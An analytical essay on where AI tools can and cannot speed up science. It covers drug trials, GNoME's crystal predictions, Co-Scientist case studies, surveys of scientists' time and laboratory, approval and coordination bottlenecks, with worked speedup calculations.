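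No drug discovered by AI has yet completed its trials and reached the market, according to Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*. The closest exception is baricitinib, an existing arthritis medicine that the company BenevolentAI identified with its software as a possible Covid-19 treatment. US regulators authorized that use within a year (Channing and Ghosh, 2025, *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*). Doctors already knew the drug's safety and dose, so the project could skip most of the development pipeline, and the pandemic emergency shortened the rest.

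The first approval of a newly designed molecule will be weak evidence of AI's effect on success rates. At Chancellor's rates, about 8 of 56 drugs entering Phase II would reach the market even if AI had not improved their chances. A fair test needs dozens of completed Phase II trials and a comparison group. Its results will also lag behind current AI, because the drugs now finishing trials were designed with older tools. Insilico Medicine had chosen rentosertib by early 2021, so the drug's trial results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

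### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Materials scientists also have far more candidates than they can test. In 2023 Google DeepMind released predictions from GNoME, a model that searches for new inorganic crystals, the kind of solid used in batteries and computer chips. GNoME starts mainly from known crystals, swaps some of their elements and predicts the energy of the result. A crystal is likely to be stable if no combination of other compounds made of the same elements has a lower energy. Slower physics calculations then check the promising crystals, and the model is trained further on the results.

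Channing and Ghosh report that GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and that outside researchers have made 736 of them, about one in 3,000. Hardly anyone has tried to make the others, so the low ratio does not show that those predictions were wrong. The laboratories made the 736 crystals independently, without working from GNoME's list. Their results are therefore evidence that the predictions are often right, but they provide little evidence on whether GNoME sped up discovery. Google DeepMind singled out about 380,000 of the structures as the most stable, and a laboratory that made one of these every day would need more than 1,000 years to make them all.

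Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined Google DeepMind's predictions of stable crystals in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were close variants of known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Google DeepMind stood by its paper, saying that it had greatly enlarged the number of candidate materials and that scientists had already made hundreds of them. Both positions can be right, because the company had predicted that the crystals would be stable, while the critics wanted to know whether they were useful. Neither side said how many of the crystals had found a use.

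Stability is a poor predictor of whether a material is useful, just as binding is a poor predictor of whether a drug helps patients. A battery material must also conduct ions, survive repeated charging and be cheap to produce. But once a sample exists, a laboratory can measure many of these properties in days or weeks, so testing a material takes much less time than testing a drug. The main delay is often in making the material, and automated laboratories may shorten it. Researchers also need a reason to choose one crystal over the rest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that scientists are unlikely to pay for experiments on AI-generated hypotheses unless they have good reason to expect a result. A model that predicted conductivity or cost as well as GNoME predicts stability would give them such a reason.

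## Choosing problems and designing experiments

Structure predictors, provers and screening models all start from questions that people have already chosen. A model that predicted conductivity, for example, would help a laboratory choose among GNoME's crystals only after someone had decided that the laboratory should work on batteries. People also design the experiments that test the answers. Choosing a question and designing an experiment are mostly thinking and may take little time, but a mistake in either can waste years of later work.

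### What makes a problem worth choosing

A good research problem is important, researchers have a realistic chance of solving it, and the result should change what someone does next. In the history of imatinib, the question of whether the fused gene alone could cause leukaemia met all three conditions. The disease killed most patients, biologists could test the gene in mice, and a positive result would give drug makers a reason to look for a molecule that blocked the enzyme. A negative result could have saved them a long search. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, describes protein folding as a "root node" problem, one whose solution would help researchers solve many others. DeepMind's researchers had to recognize this before they built AlphaFold.

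The time spent on such a decision is a poor guide to its effect because, as with drug candidates, choosing better can matter more than choosing faster. Suppose a laboratory takes three weeks to choose a project that lasts three years in all. Choosing takes 2 percent of the time, so by Amdahl's formula an instant choice would speed up the project by a factor of only 1.02. Suppose also that one project in five produces a result that other scientists use, so the laboratory works for an average of 15 years per useful result. If better choices raised the chance to two in five, that average would fall to seven and a half years. A tool that chose instantly but lowered the chance from 20 to 19 percent would raise the average, because the laboratory would lose more time on unsuccessful projects than it saved on choosing.

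When it published its research on Co-Scientist in May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the search for ideas a significant bottleneck. Two months later, in *Conjecture Machines*, it wrote that most scientists have plenty of ideas and struggle to know which ones to pursue. If that is right, a system that only adds ideas makes the choice harder, and most of the value of a tool like Co-Scientist depends on how well it ranks ideas.

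### What a good experiment needs

To design an experiment, researchers decide what to compare, which controls to include and what result would count as an answer. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested 25 drugs against liver scarring in organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. They gave organoids a signalling protein that causes scarring and compared those that also received a drug with those that did not. Other organoids received neither the protein nor a drug, to show what healthy tissue looked like. Three drugs that had worked in the team's earlier experiments worked again, which suggested that the method could detect a real effect.

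The team measured collagen, the main material of scars, and counted cells at the same time. A drug that killed the cells that make collagen would also reduce scarring, so without the cell count the team could have mistaken a toxic drug for a treatment. One of the drugs turned out to be too toxic to develop further.

A design flaw such as a missing cell count can waste much more time than the design took. If a team designs an experiment in two weeks and runs it for six months, repeating the run once takes 13 times as long as the design did.

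Some design questions can't be answered by following a fixed procedure. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of natural experiments, in which researchers compare people affected by an outside event with people who weren't. The comparison is fair only if the event happened for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and researchers have to judge how credible that assumption is. They also have to decide whether a statistically significant effect is large enough to matter.

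### The argument that judgement stays human

Agrawal and colleagues argue that parts of research will still need human judgement, especially where data are sparse. They use "judgement" to mean the ability to assess the practical and moral significance of actual and possible states of the world. It includes weighing conflicting aims, drawing analogies and guessing at causes.

Their argument starts from three features that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says make a problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a way to generate it by simulation. Protein folding, one of the problems AI has handled best so far, has all three. The choice of a research problem usually lacks the last two, because scientists disagree about what makes a result valuable and have few comparable past cases to learn from.

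Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the point with metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals whose inventors won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Richard Robson had the idea of linking metal ions and molecules in the pattern of a diamond. They formed an ordered crystal full of large cavities, though most chemists of the time would have expected a tangle. This opened up a vast range of possible materials, which researchers can now search with AI. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to build a model for finding frameworks that can capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether the candidates would bind the gas well enough, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that their aim was to try new techniques, not to identify materials conclusively.

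Their prediction that judgement will stay human for roughly the next ten years is an assumption of their model. They do not rule out that AI will match human judgement later, and some of their own evidence suggests it could do so sooner. They describe the ARC puzzles as a typical case of the reasoning AI finds hard. In these puzzles, a person or program sees a few examples of coloured grids and has to guess the rule that turns one into another. In early 2024 leading models struggled to score above 9 percent, but by the end of that year OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.5 percent. On a harder version, scores fell to the low single digits in 2025, but by January 2026 the best systems had reached 54 percent, close to the individual human baseline of 60 percent.

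Progress at that rate gives little reason to expect a ten-year gap. But the puzzles differ importantly from problem choice, because each has a correct answer that a computer can check at once. Hassabis has proposed a harder test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

### A hypothesis from mug shots

AI has already helped generate research questions in a field with abundant data. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. By law, the decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses. The researchers trained an image model to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage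 points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference between people arrested for violent and for nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Age, gender, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied explained only 22 percent of the variation in the model's predictions. The model had therefore picked up something else, but its predictions did not reveal what it was. Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program alter mug shots to make the predicted chance of jail as high or as low as possible while changing little else. They showed pairs of these synthetic faces to paid participants, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. The participants' accuracy rose from just above chance to nearly 70 percent.

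The volunteers then described the difference, and many said it was how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and the ratings matched the model's predictions. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held constant, and volunteers named a second feature, a heavy or round face. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the difference for heavy faces was 7 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society knew of neither pattern.

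This is good evidence that a narrow tool can reveal patterns that experts have missed. It also supports the view that such tools work alongside human judgement, because people chose the subject, obtained the data and named the features. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave it to later research to prove that the features influence judges. As a small step towards that, they asked volunteers to play the judge and varied the defendants' faces at random. The volunteers also jailed badly groomed and thin-faced defendants more often. The study did not measure whether the procedure saves time.

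Another method starts from a theory. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan in which an algorithm searches for cases where people's behaviour contradicts an economic theory of choice under risk. A researcher still has to supply the theory and pick the contradictions worth explaining.

### Co-Scientist and the superbugs

Co-Scientist covers a much wider range of subjects. It consists of several agents, based on Google's general model Gemini, that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The agents can search the web and scientific databases and use AlphaFold (Thakur, 2026, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*). Researchers set the goal and decide which proposals to test.

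The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, a process that can spread antibiotic resistance. His team found that the DNA makes its own virus-like shell and picks up tails from viruses that infect other species, which let it enter new hosts (He, Patkowski et al., 2025). Before this was public, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with his team's at the top.

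The team chose a solved problem on purpose, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) explains that they did so because a new hypothesis from an AI system can take decades to validate. The team had the answer but had not published it, so they could check Co-Scientist's reply at once and be fairly sure that it had not found the answer in print.

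The result is impressive, but it comes from a single question written by people who already knew the answer. They may have unintentionally given hints by including the most relevant background. The article *ay ay ay ai* notes that all the background they supplied was public, and Penadés has said that the system put together pieces of the answer that were already in the literature. Combining scattered findings is a real scientific skill, but it is easier when someone has already asked the right question.

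Google DeepMind says the insight would have saved the team years. That is plausible, but much of the decade went into laboratory work, and a team that started with five hypotheses would still have had to test them. One of the other four explanations was new to Penadés, and his team is now investigating it. The result will be more informative than the original match, because nobody knows the answer yet.

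### Co-Scientist and liver scarring

Guan and colleagues used Co-Scientist to choose some of the drugs in their organoid experiment, and in this case nobody knew the results beforehand. They asked it how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity but not the DNA sequence, might contribute to scarring. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein that control such changes. Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, reviewed the literature and picked two other targets.

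Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, while drugs against Peltz's two targets had no effect. The most promising was vorinostat, an approved cancer medicine. It caused a 91 percent reduction in one scarring-related change in how the cells' DNA is packed.

Such a small comparison cannot show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of five targets work, a system picking three at random will include both 30 percent of the time. *Science Research Proposals Made to Order* reports that people also helped with the selection, with experts choosing the three targets from 15 top-ranked proposals. In a similar test on leukaemia, experts chose five drugs from 30, and three of the five worked in cells. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that a handful of papers had already linked one of the successful liver drugs to scarring. Success in organoids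 also may not carry over to patients, since many earlier drugs for liver scarring looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in trials.

Co-Scientist also helped to design the experiments. At its suggestion, the team measured gene activity in more than 600,000 individual cells. In a study of an eye disease that damages central vision, FutureHouse's system Robin similarly recommended measuring gene activity in retinal cells treated with a certain compound, according to Thakur. The measurement showed increased activity in a gene that helps move fats out of cells, which gave the researchers a new lead. These were sensible uses of established methods. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) likewise notes that both systems dealt largely with straightforward hypotheses, such as that a given drug will work against a given disease.

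In both Co-Scientist cases, scientists chose the disease or puzzle and how to approach it. The cases are evidence that AI can propose good answers to a well-chosen question, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can choose the question. They also provide little evidence about the limits of current AI, because Guan and colleagues used a version built on Gemini 2.0, two generations behind the Gemini models of late 2026.

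### More papers on fewer topics

Tools can affect which problems researchers choose even when they aren't used to make that choice, because researchers tend to take on work that their tools make easy. In the largest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It found 310,957 such papers, 0.75 percent of the total.

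Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.4 years sooner. The difference in output remained when the researchers compared scientists who had started their careers in similar positions, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

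To measure the range of topics, they used another model to map each paper to a point based on its title and abstract, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.6 percent shorter for AI papers than for other papers. The pattern held in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that more people were working on the same topic without building on each other's results.

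Hao and colleagues examined why scientists used AI more on some topics than on others. The amount of available data mattered a great deal, while a topic's funding and earlier impact made almost no difference. The researchers worry that questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, will be neglected.

Their measurements support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that AI shrinks the range of topics science studies. They compare AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1 percent of the total, so science as a whole may be as varied as before. Some of these scientists might also have studied the same data-rich topics without AI. One result suggests the opposite of the claim, since the papers that cite a given AI paper cover a slightly wider range than those that cite other papers. The narrowing would matter much more if most research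 came to depend on such tools.

Language models may have a different effect. Hao and colleagues cover mainly older methods, and their results for the newest models are preliminary. A study by Kusumegi and others, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, found that scientists who adopted language models posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints, depending on the field's preprint server, and that people who searched the literature with AI drew on more varied sources.

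### Why AlphaFold had the opposite effect

After AlphaFold2, biologists turned towards proteins that had received little attention. The most likely reason for the contrast is where each tool gets its data. The most common methods in the papers that Hao and colleagues examined include statistical classifiers and image-recognition networks, which scientists usually fit to data on the subject they are studying. These methods therefore help most on subjects that already have a lot of data. AlphaFold2 also needed a lot of data, but its developers supplied it, so biologists could use its predictions for a protein that nobody had studied.

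The studies also measure different things. Research on AlphaFold2 counted papers and structures for individual proteins, while Hao and colleagues mapped papers by general subject. Two papers on different proteins may lie close together on that map, so biologists could study a wider range of proteins while the range of subjects narrowed.

If the data explanation is right, tools that supply missing information will broaden research, while tools that need information from their users will concentrate it. Two examples don't establish this, but a study by Kim, cited by Agrawal and colleagues, is consistent with it. The study found that AI tools speed up work in data-rich areas but may not bring researchers into data-poor ones without deliberate effort. Hao and colleagues recommend building AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data.

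### How large these steps are and what could do them

No one seems to have a good measurement of how much of a project's time goes into choosing the problem or designing the experiments. Blekhman's figure of 5 percent for reading and forming hypotheses was only an illustration. The share is probably small in laboratory science, and if so, doing these steps faster would save little time.

Choosing problems and designing experiments better could be worth far more than doing so faster, but the gain depends on how closely scientists' choices already match the eventual value of the results. Like the predictive validity of a drug test, this match is hard to measure, because researchers would also have to carry out the projects they had ranked low.

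Narrow tools can do parts of this work. The image model in the mug-shot study found a pattern worth investigating, but it had no information on whether that pattern mattered more than other questions about the courts. Comparing research problems takes broad knowledge of what the field has already learned, which methods work, what they cost and who would use the answer. Co-Scientist is built on a general model for this reason. As with proofs, though, a general model could be used for this step alone, returning a ranked list of problems and leaving the decision to people.

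Training a system to make such choices well may be harder than training a prover. Lean could check AlphaProof's practice proofs automatically, but developers might wait ten years to learn whether a system had chosen a good research problem.

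## Running experiments, getting approval and coordinating people

After scientists have designed an experiment, much of the remaining time goes to three kinds of delay, which need different remedies. Some steps take as long as the biology requires, such as growing cells, waiting for animals to age or keeping patients on a drug for a year. Other steps wait for something scarce, such as an instrument, a trained technician or money. The rest wait for people to decide or agree, as when an ethics committee reviews a study, two universities negotiate a contract or a journal looks for referees.

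### Where the months go

A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and her pups need another six to eight weeks before they can breed. Each generation takes at least nine weeks, so a project that needs three generations to combine several altered genes takes at least six months of breeding. Adding cages gives the laboratory more mice but doesn't shorten the wait. Blekhman adds that some mouse models of disease give a first meaningful result only after the animals have aged.

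The wait for an instrument, by contrast, depends on how many other people want to use it. In the simplest model of a queue, jobs arrive at random and take random lengths of time. If the instrument is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average job length. If jobs average one day and the instrument is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is nine days. If AI tools lead scientists to request 5 percent more experiments, use rises to 94.5 percent and the wait to 17 days. Making the instrument 12.5 percent faster would instead lower use to 80 percent and the wait to less than four days. Real facilities book time in slots and turn some work away, so their numbers would differ, but waits at a busy facility are very sensitive to small changes in demand or capacity.

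Decisions by other people can take longer than either. Blekhman, a biologist, estimates that it takes 12 to 18 months from submitting a grant application to receiving the award, and that most applicants spend years revising and resubmitting. He says it also takes many months to get approval for work with people or animals, agree contracts for sharing data and materials, or get access to protected genetic data. Journals now take months just to find referees, and revisions can take years. These are one scientist's estimates, but they fit the experience of the Bouncer group, which published its fertilization results in *Cell* almost 15 months after first posting them.

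Some of these waits overlap. A laboratory can often apply for an approval while it negotiates a contract, and it may have money from an earlier grant while it waits for the next.

### How scientists spend their working hours

US professors expect to spend less than half their working time on research. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) uses a survey of about 4,100 professors who do some research. They expected to average 20 hours a week on research over the next five years, 7 on raising money, and 24 on everything else, including teaching, administration and clinical work.

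Much of the fundraising time goes into writing proposals. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (2015) found that lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal and their co-investigators 55 hours. At that rate, seven hours a week is enough time to lead about three proposals a year. The hours applicants reported were unrelated to whether they won the grant. Funders could perhaps ask for shorter applications without choosing worse projects, although strong applicants may need less time to write a good application.

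Administration also takes up many of the hours that professors count as research. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, has surveyed scientists with federal grants. In both 2006 and 2012, they spent 42.3 percent of their research time on administrative requirements, according to slides from the National Academies. The burden was heavier outside physics and mathematics. In a later survey, the figure was 44.6 percent at one university and 46.6 percent at others in its category, according to Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU, 2020).

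The 2012 survey had more than 13,400 respondents at 99 institutions, but the National Academies give its response rate as only 26 percent. People with the most paperwork may have been the most eager to answer, or may have had the least time to do so.

These surveys can be combined only roughly, because they covered different groups of scientists. About 12 hours a week remain for research itself if the 42.3 percent comes out of the 20 research hours alone, or about 16 if it also applies to the seven hours of fundraising. This suggests that a US professor spends about a quarter to a third of a 51-hour week on active research.

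Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, gives a more detailed breakdown. It compares AI use in 207,000 research sessions with SciNet, a dataset of 7,262 research tasks and the hours researchers spend on each per year. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), explains that SciNet's developers built it with a language model, so its hours are estimates rather than time-diary records. In SciNet, 63.4 percent of researchers' time goes to work other than research, such as teaching and reviewing. The remaining 36.6 percent goes to research, close to the 38 percent in the survey of professors.

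SciNet estimates that scientists spend 28.6 percent of their time gathering data, 27.6 percent analysing it, and 16 percent writing and communicating. But only 11.5 percent of their sessions in the general version of Claude concerned gathering data, while 32 percent concerned writing and communication. Use was especially low where someone has to collect the data physically, as in clinical work and biochemistry. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found a similar pattern among 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

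Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026). If AI did all their other work instantly, they could spend all their time on physical work and do 2.5 times as much of it. A laboratory would need more staff or robots to do more than that.

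Figures like these measure effort, not waiting time. A biologist works on other projects while her mice age, so two years of ageing may require only a few weeks of work. Time-use surveys therefore help to estimate how many projects a laboratory can finish per year, but they are little use for predicting how soon any one project will end.

### What 637 scientists reported in 2026

The best evidence on how AI has affected these steps is a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) published it in *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study also examined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

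Scientists who reported a net time saving from AI said they saved just under seven hours a week on average and put most of that time back into research, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). The average for all scientists is lower, because this figure excludes those who reported no net saving.

A typical professor spends 20 hours on research, so one who added all seven hours at the old pace would do about 1.35 times as much. Most scientists probably gain less, because some of the seven hours go to other work and because extra desk time does not add instruments or mice.

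Checking AI outputs also takes time. Hall reports that 89 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already allow for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of that time checking keeps a little over five hours.

About 44 percent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports, from an interview with study co-lead Mihai Codreanu, that nearly a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection limited them most. That share rose to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Most of the scientists therefore had some other main constraint.

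Codreanu also told Gamble that checking means different things in different fields. A computer scientist reviews code, while a biologist may have to run an experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on checking. He said the time spent checking physical predictions is the bottleneck, because checking them means running the experiment.

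Hall notes that the researchers recruited the survey's scientists through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users. Google sells AI tools, so its figure for time saved deserves more suspicion than the finding that users must check the output. The scientists described changes over two years from memory, and the survey had no comparison group without AI.

A growing backlog can have other causes too. If a laboratory comes up with 12 testable ideas a year and can test 10, its backlog grows by two a year even without AI. If budget cuts reduce its capacity to eight tests, the backlog grows by four a year. The survey did not measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. About half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so some of the extra ideas may be easy to test but not very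 valuable.

### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* extends the survey's main theme into a general argument. The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a cycle of conjectures and refutations, in which scientists propose bold ideas and then try to prove them wrong. The paper argues that AI agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap to produce, while refutations still depend on physical experiments and institutions, which are slow and expensive. It names mathematics and computer science as the main exceptions, because a computer can do the checking, and says the gap between conjecture and refutation is widening in most other fields.

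Biomedical tests are also less conclusive than formal proof checks. A proof check settles whether a statement is true, but a drug may work in one experiment by chance. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each test in the field as slow, costly and only partly informative.

Suppose one in ten of a laboratory's hypotheses is true, and an experiment gives a positive result for 80 percent of true hypotheses and 5 percent of false ones. After one positive result, a hypothesis is 64 percent likely to be true. A second positive result from an independent experiment raises that to 97 percent. Now suppose an AI system adds many weaker ideas, so that only one hypothesis in 50 is true. One positive result then makes a hypothesis only 25 percent likely to be true, and two make it 84 percent likely. The laboratory has more hypotheses to test and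 needs more tests to confirm each one. A system that ranked hypotheses well would have the opposite effect.

Blekhman's version for biology gives more weight to institutions. He argues that AI speeds up analysis and reading, which rarely set the pace, and that funding a proposal within four weeks would cut "years of wasted time". How much a project gains from faster decisions depends on where one starts and stops the clock. Consider an invented project with the following steps:

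| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Getting a grant | 15 |
| Approvals and contracts | 4 |
| Breeding and ageing mice | 8 |
| Waiting for instruments and staff | 4 |
| Analysis and writing | 3 |
| Journal review | 6 |

The project takes 40 months if the steps happen one after another. But if the laboratory already has funding and other scientists can use its results as soon as it posts them, only the four middle steps count, and they take 19 months. The next table gives the overall speedup in both cases.

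| Change | Grant application to journal (40 months) | Funded project to first posting (19 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and writing take no time | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| No waiting for instruments or staff | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Grants, approvals and journal review take half as long | 1.45 | 1.12 |
| All of these | 1.95 | 1.90 |

On the longer count, Blekhman is right that faster institutions would help far more than a perfect tool for analysis and writing, but on the shorter count they would help slightly less. His argument is therefore strongest for new laboratories, which often cannot start without a grant, and for results that doctors or regulators will not use until a journal has reviewed them. Even if every other step took no time, breeding and ageing the mice would limit the speedup to a factor of 5 on the longer count and 2.4 on the shorter one.

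Blekhman expects large gains eventually. He compares AI with the computers of the 1980s, which had little visible effect on productivity until the late 1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around them. Research institutions could also reorganise, but he does not expect better models alone to make them do so.

### Robots that work through the night

Automated laboratories use robots to prepare samples, run experiments and measure the results, often with software that chooses the next experiment. They mainly make up for a shortage of lab workers. The chemistry system completed 688 experiments in eight days, and most of its roughly fortyfold gain came from running 16 samples at once. Automated laboratories can also shorten a single project in which each batch depends on the one before, because they can work through nights and weekends.

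That system ran 43 batches. A chemist who also handled 16 samples at once and finished two batches per working day would need 21.5 working days, or about 30 calendar days, so the robot's eight days would be nearly four times as fast. Most of this gain comes from the robot's longer working hours. That advantage disappears if each batch takes a week to react or grow, because the chemist can leave it running overnight too.

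So far, robots can do only a few kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Handling real materials also raises safety problems that software does not.

Cost is another limit. Zou says existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive, and Google DeepMind expects building them out to cost more than any single laboratory or institution can afford. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of these laboratories. The United Kingdom has the Materials Innovation Factory, which cost £81 million. Google DeepMind, which is itself investing in automated laboratories, suggests that governments build central facilities and let outside scientists apply to use them, as US national laboratories already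 do with some large instruments.

### More laboratory space and faster decisions

Ordinary laboratories can also relieve a capacity shortage, and they can do experiments that robots cannot. Google DeepMind proposes that public research bodies rent out bench space and instrument time to scientists who want to test computer predictions. The company has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses from its agents. In the queue model, a little spare capacity shortens waits a great deal. But it also leaves expensive instruments idle some of the time, which funders may see as waste.

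Access to equipment and materials can also change the experiment. One reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that Robin, FutureHouse's system, proposed testing its eye-disease drugs with a certain type of retinal cell and fragments of light-sensing cells. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads, which were easier to get and faster to work with. This allowed the test to happen sooner, but it may have modeled the disease less faithfully.

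More equipment does not speed up a project that is waiting for approval. Blekhman describes how Capable, a San Francisco start-up, dealt with several kinds of delay at once. The company announced that it could go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data within 24 hours. AI design is only one of the six parts of its system, which also include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests in cells and mice. Capable built its own animal facility, kept veterinarians and researchers on standby, and got its protocols approved in advance.

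Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from the laboratory and not from the AI. That goes slightly too far, because all six parts had to be fast. A design step that took a month would also have ruled out results in a day. A 24-hour cycle is also too short to show effects that take weeks to appear in an animal, so such a laboratory can filter out poor candidates quickly but still needs longer tests for the rest.

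With pre-approval, a committee reviews a standard procedure once, before a project starts, and later experiments that stay within its limits can begin immediately. The animals have the same protection, because the committee has still reviewed what will happen to them. Routine experiments gain most, because a new kind of experiment still has to wait for a full review.

Regulators and funders can sometimes act much faster than usual. The US regulator approved imatinib in less than three months, while reviews have recently averaged about 16 months. But imatinib had unusually clear results in a deadly disease, and a regulator could not review every drug this quickly without more staff. Reviews take time partly because people have to judge the evidence and partly because applications wait in a queue, and only the waiting time can be cut without reducing scrutiny.

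AI may be making these queues longer. Google DeepMind reports that scientists are using it to write more and more grant applications and papers. Good writing used to help reviewers recognise careful applicants, but it no longer separates strong proposals from weak ones. If funders award the same number of grants, doubling the applications halves the average chance of success and gives reviewers twice as much to read. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which may help it judge them but also take time.

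The company wants reviewers to use AI too, starting with tasks such as finding errors. Many journals and funders ban this, though some reviewers do it secretly. A narrow tool that checked statistics or citations could shorten each review while leaving funding decisions to people.

### The cost of working together

Scientists also spend time keeping one another informed, and the time each person spends grows with the size of the team. Suppose every member of a team talks to every other member for half an hour a week. Each person spends two hours a week talking in a team of five, four and a half in a team of ten, and nine and a half in a team of 20, which is nearly a quarter of a 40-hour week. Doubling the team from ten to 20 people therefore gives only 1.7 times as many hours for other work. Real teams reduce this time by dividing into groups, but then someone has to coordinate the groups.

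Adding people also takes a long time. Blekhman notes that training an independent scientist takes years and that visa problems can delay foreign recruits by months or more. A laboratory that suddenly has more good hypotheses than it can test cannot quickly hire enough skilled people to test them.

AI can remove some coordination by letting one person do work that used to need two. Google DeepMind points out that many scientists lack the skills to build their own software. A biologist who can describe an analysis and get working code in minutes no longer has to wait for a programmer. The company thinks this could make small teams more capable and reverse the trend towards large ones. But the biologist loses the programmer's second look at the analysis, which is one reason checking AI output takes so much time. Scheduling and paperwork may also be easy to hand over to AI, but a team that disagrees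 about what its results mean still has to settle the disagreement itself.

### Processes that nobody can hurry

Robots and faster committees cannot speed up biological processes such as ageing in mice. Google DeepMind writes that automation cannot rush "nature's clock". Researchers can instead choose a different test that gives an answer earlier. Guan and colleagues tested liver drugs on organoids, which took far less time than following patients until their liver scarring healed or worsened. Doctors can also measure an early sign of recovery, such as blood counts in leukaemia, instead of waiting to see how long patients live.

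As in drug screening, a quicker test saves time only if it predicts the slower outcome well. To check this, researchers have to follow enough animals or patients to the end at least once. AI can search the records of completed studies for better early signs, which could shorten many later experiments. For a new disease or a new kind of treatment, those records do not exist yet, so the first study has to run its full length.

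## How far several narrow tools together can raise the limit

Amdahl's limit for one tool applies only if every other step stays the same. Several tools together can raise the limit by speeding up more of the steps. A laboratory that studies aging in mice, for example, cannot make the mice age faster, but it can use narrow tools for many of the other steps. Some tools also change the sequence of steps, for example by making an experiment unnecessary.

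### Ten steps and up to ten tools

Suppose a project has ten steps of equal length, and narrow tools make them instant one by one. The last column of the table includes the time needed to prepare each tool's input and check its output, assumed to be 2 percent of the project's original time per tool.

| Steps made instant | Ceiling | Ceiling with handover costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
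| 3 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.67 |
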